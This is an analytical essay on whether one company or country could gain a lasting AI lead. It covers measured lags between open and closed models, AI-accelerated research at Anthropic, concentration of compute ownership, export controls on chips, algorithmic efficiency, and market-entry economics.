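Here ηa is the amount of AI labour per person, and σ measures how easily AI can replace people. At σ = 2, a 1% increase in AI labour raises total effective labour by 0.5% when AI and human labour are equal, and by 0.9% when there is a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour. Imperfect replacement would therefore weaken the feedback at first, but would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

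That answer works only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, people remain a bottleneck, so effective labour approaches a ceiling however much AI a country adds. If the leader and the follower both had plenty of AI, they would both end up near that ceiling, and the deployment gap would close.

Sytsma also assumes that the follower closes the same percentage of the gap each year, however wide the gap is. But a follower that is far behind has more to copy, so it might close a larger percentage. He acknowledges in a footnote that this would make divergence less common and turn an endlessly widening lead into a very large but finite one. For instance, if λx were 0.1 − 0.05Δx and deployment had no effect, the technology gap would stop growing when the leader's technology was about seven times as good as the follower's. He also mentions that catching up might slow down when the gap is small, since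 the newest technology may be the hardest to copy.

Some advantages may matter less as they grow. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) discusses a comparison between models with exponentially growing training budgets and "meek" models with constant ones. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum score, the meek models eventually catch up, even though the gap in computing power keeps growing. If one AI does 99.9% of jobs correctly and another does 99%, the first makes a tenth as many mistakes but gets only about 1% more jobs right. The income gap would depend on how much customers would pay to avoid rare mistakes. A lead in the number or speed of AI workers would not reach such a limit so soon.

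The model has only two blocs, so it has no alliances or outside suppliers. It also leaves out trade in goods, which Sytsma says could either widen or narrow the gap. He assumes competitive markets within each bloc, so the results apply to rival countries or alliances and are of little use in judging whether one company could keep a monopoly.

The sign of λx matters more than anything else in the simulations, and recent data on AI models offer an indirect check on it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the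 gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%.

If the gap to the tenth-ranked model shrank at a constant rate, that rate was about 0.35 a year, slightly faster than the fastest diffusion in Sytsma's range. The comparison is rough, because leaderboard points measure people's preferences and the model in tenth place keeps changing. Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition caused the gaps to shrink. Judging from their data, λx seems to have been negative recently for public models, but it could still turn positive once AI does most of the research.

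## Evidence on how long leads in AI last

Several groups have measured leads in months, because leaderboard points show whether a gap is narrowing but not how long a follower needs to close it. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights are kept secret. By these measures, the best open models are usually three to ten months behind. There is also new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which could make such a lag matter more.

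### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November (153.5). On those scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so Epoch resamples the test results many times and recalculates the scores. It counts an earlier leader as matched if the open model beats it in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to the open model, because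 the earlier leader may still score higher in most of them.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score outright. The average gap in score was 8 points, compared with 7 in the earlier study. Four months is probably a low estimate, because OpenAI's best score rose by about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

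Lags in particular abilities have been longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its results, includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, on which open models were about seven months behind closed ones. In October, Epoch tested models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

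In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had previously found lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

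This is the best evidence of a narrowing gap, because the same organisation measured the gap both times. Epoch found a longer lag in October, but it used different tests, so its finding does not show that the gap widened again. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match two large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

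### China and the United States

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags are also rough measures of the gap between the two countries. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the marking of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

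p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit the results and rescales them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 96% and 90%.

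Other comparisons use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the performance gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. But a small gap can hide a large difference near the top of a test, where a model that scores 94% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97%.

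Observers disagreed most about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. After it outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular leaderboard, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind, with a minimum of four.

The two governments' testers also found a substantial gap in cyber abilities. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 weaknesses in software used by the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

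The most recent estimate is less favourable to China than the percentages suggest. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, a crackdown on distillation and other pressures.

### The leading companies

The gaps between the top closed developers are much smaller. In Epoch's May 2026 data, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped, so their order is uncertain. Google had the highest score in November 2025, OpenAI in December and Google again in February. OpenAI retook first place two weeks later.

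Frequent releases help explain why these leads are so short. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since AI agents became the main focus of competition, compared with every 213 days between 2022 and 2024. A company that is ahead today may be behind after a rival's next release, though nobody outside the companies knows how their unreleased models compare.

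### Why the trend depends on the test

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time has roughly halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the current era of agents, they passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six. However, three eras are a small sample, and by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, closed developers may have moved well beyond it.

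*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds the opposite trend. For a series of scores, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open one. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. It is now four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are mostly secret.

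Open-model developers probably tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, which would make the lag measured on private tests more reliable. But some private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores, and OpenAI had access to one of the private tests.

The measured length of o1-preview's lead over open models depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek-R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, an open model took 8.5 months to match it. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, no open model had matched o1 after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

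| Measured by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, some secret tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
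| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Work by AI agents | 4.8–6 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

### What the lags leave out

These figures compare released models, but a developer can use a model in its own research before selling it. Epoch notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Anthropic released its Fable model about 114 days after it finished training Mythos.

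If the leader waits 114 days to release its models and a follower releases immediately, a follower that is four months behind in released models is nearly eight months behind the leader's best internal model. In practice, followers also wait before releasing, so the gap is smaller than that. GPT-4's delay was longer than the recent one, so there is no sign in these two cases that the lead in unreleased models is growing.

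The lags also reflect whatever followers gain by copying leaders' models. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain its weak cyber results. If followers depend heavily on distillation, the lags don't measure how quickly followers could advance once leaders stopped selling their models.

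Benchmarks may also not measure what customers pay for. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on the tests they chose. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its model.

Customers have kept paying for the best models even though cheaper ones are a few months behind. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

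But customers also use open models heavily. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice what OpenAI was processing for software developers at the end of March. Use of both open and closed models can grow quickly while the market expands, so these figures don't yet show whether customers would keep paying extra for a lead of a few months.

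### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

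Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation, which mainly used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations, both about the measurements. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference might also mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals.

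METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

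Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That is a sensible precaution for a company trying to protect a lead, and it suggests that Anthropic thinks its rivals don't already know everything it knows.

METR's other work is consistent with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

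### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's contribution, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the change.

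In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July.

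In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and METR's estimate is better evidence of what has already happened.

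Cotra calculates that if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A rival six months behind might then still be far from superintelligence when the leader reached it. But a single year of faster progress is not enough to show that the speedup will compound.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

If progress speeds up, a follower that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability. Mowshowitz made this point about Kimi K3 when he wrote that "the months are denser now". *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's measurements, estimates that the length of coding tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every three and a half months, compared with every seven months in the original trend. At the original pace, a leader seven months ahead could handle tasks twice as long as the follower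 could, but at the recent pace it can handle tasks four times as long.

If followers share fully in the acceleration, their lag in months should shrink. Open models were three months behind in October 2025. If leaders and followers had both doubled their pace then, the gap in ability would have stayed the same, but the lag would have halved to a month and a half. If only the leaders had sped up, the lag would have grown to seven and a half months by October 2026.

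Epoch's recent lags of six to seven months in cyber and about seven months in furniture assembly are much closer to the second case. This supports the view that leaders will pull away, but it is far from conclusive. Open models were already six to ten months behind in cyber during 2025, by AISI's measure, so Epoch's cyber figure may not reflect any increase. Epoch's general index is a fairer guide, and its gap had grown only from 7 points to 8 by May, with a margin of error on the second figure from 7 to 11.

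People who expect AI capabilities to spread can point out that no developer has yet kept a long lead. Among the cases here, GPT-4 came closest, since open models needed more than a year to match it on WeirdML. Competing closed developers now overtake one another within weeks or months. Followers can also do their own research with AI, including open models that nobody can withdraw. But these leads all ended while people still did much of the research, so they may not show how long a lead would last once AI does most of it.

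### Measurements that would settle it

Epoch could repeat its general comparison for the second half of 2026, using the same method and more private tests. A lag of one or two months would suggest that followers are accelerating too. If the lag rose to eight or nine months and kept rising, the leaders would be pulling away. Researchers would also need to know when developers finished training their best internal models, because release dates could hide a growing lead.

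METR has examined only one company in this depth. With similar access to OpenAI, Google and a leading Chinese developer, it could check whether all of them are speeding up by about the same amount. If Anthropic's research were twice as fast as before and a Chinese rival's only 1.2 times as fast, the rival would fall further behind unless it made up the difference by copying.

The crackdown on distillation could show how much followers depend on copying. If Chinese models fall further behind only in the abilities that American companies have stopped exposing, distillation probably accounted for much of their progress. If they fall further behind in everything, a shortage of chips is a more likely explanation.

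Researchers could separately measure the economic value of a lead by tracking how much more customers pay for the best model than for one six months older, and how quickly that premium disappears once a rival catches up. If customers kept paying the premium after rivals had matched the leader's abilities, the leader would have an advantage that lags in months don't measure.

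## Whether one actor could control the supply of computing power

A rival that matches the leader's model still needs chips to run it. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, but a new data centre takes months or years to build, and a chip that one company is using is not available to another. People who expect a lasting monopoly therefore see compute as the advantage that would survive a leak of the weights. People who expect the lead to fade answer that compute has many owners, and that better software keeps reducing how much a newcomer needs.

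### What chips limit

The number of copies of an AI that a company can run is its compute divided by the compute each copy uses. If two companies have identical models and one has ten times as many chips, that company can run ten times as many copies, or run the same number as its rival and let each think for ten times as long.

AI companies have to divide their chips between serving customers and doing research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of its models.

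Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how research depends on compute:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. A company with half its rival's research compute needs about 1.8 times its rival's labour to keep up.

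The exponents are uncertain, but the formula suggests that compute would matter more in a fully automated laboratory. At present, doubling the chips used for research speeds up progress by only 37%. Once AI does the research, chips supply the labour too, so a company that doubled its chips could double both labour and compute, which would double its rate of progress.

METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks compute explains more of it. He argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, and that AI's share falls below half once this is counted. He infers this from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw some of the company's internal data. If he is right, a company that stopped getting more chips would lose much of the speed-up.

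### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling.

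The companies that use the most compute for frontier AI do not always own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owns far more than is available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because it rents out many of its chips and uses others for services such as search and advertising.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of working world total | Main owners of the chips |
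|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | SpaceX |

The shares assume a working total of 16 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers together used about 38% of the 16 million. Their share would be about half if the total were 12 million, although a longer delay would also reduce the figures for Google DeepMind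 and Meta. OpenAI, the largest user, had between 10% and 15%.

Since then, SpaceX has agreed to rent compute to two of its competitors in AI. In May 2026, it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October. SpaceX preferred the rent to using those chips itself, so a leader with enough money may be able to get compute even from its rivals.

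A company that rents computing power could lose access to it, however. Google supplies Anthropic while competing with it, and could decline to renew a contract if it thought Anthropic was about to gain a permanent lead. A renter that wanted to dominate the economy would have to buy or build its own data centres before its suppliers became alarmed.

No company comes close to owning the world's compute. The American government is better placed to control it than any company, because the five largest owners are all under its jurisdiction. Some of their data centres are in other countries, though, where the host government could seize them or cut off their electricity.

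### How two developers could reach 80%

Epoch AI gives what it calls a naïve illustration of how quickly compute might become concentrated. Suppose two developers use 20% of the world's compute, their stock quadruples every year and the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

That comes to 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%. The formula stops working soon afterwards, because it would pass 100% after about five and a half years. By then, the two developers' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total.

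Small differences in growth have a large effect on the result:

| How much faster the two developers grow than the world | Share after 2½ years | Share after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 32% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 33% | 41% | 84% |

Epoch chose its growth rates because OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's had tripled in 2025. More recent figures are similar. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year while Anthropic's is quadrupling. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). Spending doesn't track capacity exactly, because the price of compute changes,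 but on these numbers the two companies are outgrowing the rest by roughly the third that Epoch assumed.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an item on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He expects them to be taking half of all new compute by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so the latest additions soon provide more compute than all the older chips combined. But if the two companies own less than half of the older compute, taking half of the new compute still leaves them with less than half of the total, so his forecast requires their share of new compute to keep rising past half.

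If two companies equally shared 80% of the supply of computing power, neither would have a monopoly. Each would have 40% and a strong competitor. To control the supply, one would have to merge with the other or outbid it.

### What could stop them

Spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their stock only if total production also grew that fast. Epoch calculates that spending would then have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about half of current American GDP. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically, as in the hardware loop of Sytsma's model.

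Borrowing could postpone the problem. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Each figure is about eleven times the company's current annual revenue, so both companies are relying on years of rapid growth. A developer that overestimated its growth might have to give up some of that compute, which competitors could then take over.

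A chip shortage would slow every developer, but it would not necessarily prevent concentration. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. In a shortage, chips go to whoever can pay most, and a developer with a better model can usually earn more from each chip. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which hurts a small laboratory more than one whose revenue is growing rapidly.

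The bigger obstacle may be owners who will not sell their computing power. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, part of which runs Google's own models for other companies. If Google kept the other half, and Meta and Chinese companies kept all of theirs, only about 72% of the world's compute would be available to everyone else, based on ownership shares in late 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could not reach 80% of the world's compute without persuading some of those owners to sell.

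Electricity is another limit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030, with the United States and China accounting for 80% of the growth. China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and some American state governments are resisting new data centres. An American first mover could therefore have plenty of chips but struggle to find sites with enough power to run them.

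### The chip supply chain

A first mover might try to control chip production instead of buying up existing chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most advanced AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own. All three rely heavily on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. The chips also need fast memory, much of it from South Korea.

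Any of these suppliers could seriously harm a developer by refusing to serve it. But suppliers gain from having many customers, who compete to buy their products and cannot easily dictate terms. A developer that wanted TSMC's advanced production to itself would have to offer more than all the other customers combined, and several governments might block the deal.

States have stronger ways to exclude rivals. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia. The Dutch government also stops ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to Chinese companies. These restrictions make it difficult for China to buy or make the best chips.

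American policy on selling weaker chips to China has changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the original rules, but the government restricted it in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government blocked from sale in April 2025 and allowed again a few months later. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A government that can block exports may still allow them because it wants the revenue or prefers to keep foreign developers dependent on its chips. In November 2026, Ahmed still counted the controls among Chinese developers' handicaps.

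China has responded by developing its own chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Its latest five-year plan increases investment in AI-related technology to make the country more self-reliant. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, and smugglers bring some in. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate of Chinese ownership, so the true share is above the estimated 5%.

China also has leverage, because it dominates the supply of critical minerals used in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the United States and China increasingly use export controls to exploit each other's dependence. In October 2025, China announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports, then suspended them the next month in a trade truce. If the United States tried to cut China off completely, it could therefore disrupt its own supply of chips.

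Five per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 is about a million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using. Yet by most measures the best Chinese models are only four to nine months behind. This is strong evidence that a large advantage in compute does not automatically produce a large lead in capability. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do all the research itself, because Chinese developers have benefited from American discoveries and, in some cases, from distillation. A shortage of chips would also limit how many AI workers China could run, which tests of individual models do not measure.

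Export controls apply to countries, so they do little to help one American company against another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all buy chips that Chinese developers cannot. The controls could help the United States or an alliance keep a lead, but a company that wanted a monopoly would still have to outbid its domestic rivals.

### What better algorithms do for newcomers

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ the year after.

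Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, cites an earlier figure of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023. Its own analysis tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

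If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a newcomer with 1/*k* of the leader's compute needs ln *k*/ln *a* years to match the leader's current ability. The table assumes that the newcomer gets every new algorithm but no additional chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Newcomer has a tenth of the leader's compute | Newcomer has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
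| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

A newcomer that also quadrupled its chips every year would improve 24-fold a year at the sixfold rate, and would make up a tenfold disadvantage in about nine months. But the leader would also have improved by then, and if it grew at the same pace, the newcomer would stay about nine months behind.

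The same improvement makes the leader's chips more productive too. Suppose the leader can train ten models of a certain quality in a month and a newcomer can train one. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, the leader can train sixty and the newcomer six. The newcomer may now have enough capacity to sell a useful product, but the leader still has ten times as much capacity for research. If the leader keeps the new algorithm secret, the ratio becomes sixty to one.

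Greater efficiency does not necessarily leave more chips for newcomers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of compute is falling quickly but use is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still could not meet demand.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had usually been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

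Those two views are compatible, because training a finished model takes only a small part of a leading developer's compute. Epoch rates an H100 at just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Anthropic's chips ran at 40% of that speed, the stock it was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours. A newcomer with a hundredth as many chips could perform the same number in about four months. But the newcomer could run far fewer of the experiments used to work out how to train such a model, and could serve far fewer customers once it had one.

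Some algorithms also help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this barely weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs grow only modestly in that time. But a newcomer's training runs might be a hundredth the size of the leader's, so the newcomer could know exactly how the leader's algorithm works and still get only a fraction of the benefit. In that case, the times in the table are too short.

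## Whether new firms can enter and force prices down

A first mover could keep a monopoly without controlling the world's chips if competing with it cost more than a newcomer could expect to earn. AI models cost a great deal to develop and much less to use, and markets like that often end up with very few sellers. So far, though, new developers have kept entering the market. Anthropic, which was far behind OpenAI in 2023, now has higher revenue.

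### Why development costs favour large firms

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. A developer pays a very large sum to train the model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each kind of work, and a small amount each time somebody uses it. Training and adaptation are fixed costs, so they are the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion.

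Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and 0.1 cents per answer to run. A company that sells a trillion answers has an average cost of 1.1 cents per answer, while one that sells ten trillion has an average cost of 0.2 cents. The larger company can charge half a cent and make a good profit, but that price would ruin the smaller one. Two companies of equal size would each pay for much the same development work, so a single company could supply the market more cheaply, which pushes the market towards natural monopoly.

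Higher running costs reduce the larger company's advantage. If each answer cost 1 cent to run, the smaller company's average cost would be 2 cents and the larger company's 1.1 cents, a gap of less than twofold instead of more than fivefold. Running costs matter at present, since serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Large developers also benefit from economies of scope. The same model can check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a developer that moves into another industry does not have to train a new model from scratch. A newcomer that sold AI only to lawyers would have to recover its whole training cost from them, unless it built on someone else's model.

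Fixed costs have risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Google spent $130 million on the computing power to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, nearly all of it for computing. Part of that will pay for serving customers, so the fixed cost is lower, but few newcomers could raise even a tenth of it.

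### How many firms a market can support

A textbook model shows how fixed costs limit the number of competitors. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they sell more of it. Before fixed costs, each firm earns

S/(n + 1)²

where S measures the size of the market. S is larger than the profit anyone could make, since even a single firm would earn only a quarter of it. The formula has a square because each new competitor reduces both the amount that every firm sells and the profit on each sale.

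Firms keep entering until one more would make them all lose money. If each has a fixed cost of F, the market supports √(S/F) − 1 firms, rounded down. The last column of the table shows the gap between price and running cost, as a percentage of what that gap would be if the price were just high enough that nobody would buy.

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms that survive | Gap between price and running cost |
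|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $10 billion | 9 | 10% |
| $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 2 | 33% |
| $4,000 billion | $10 billion | 19 | 5% |
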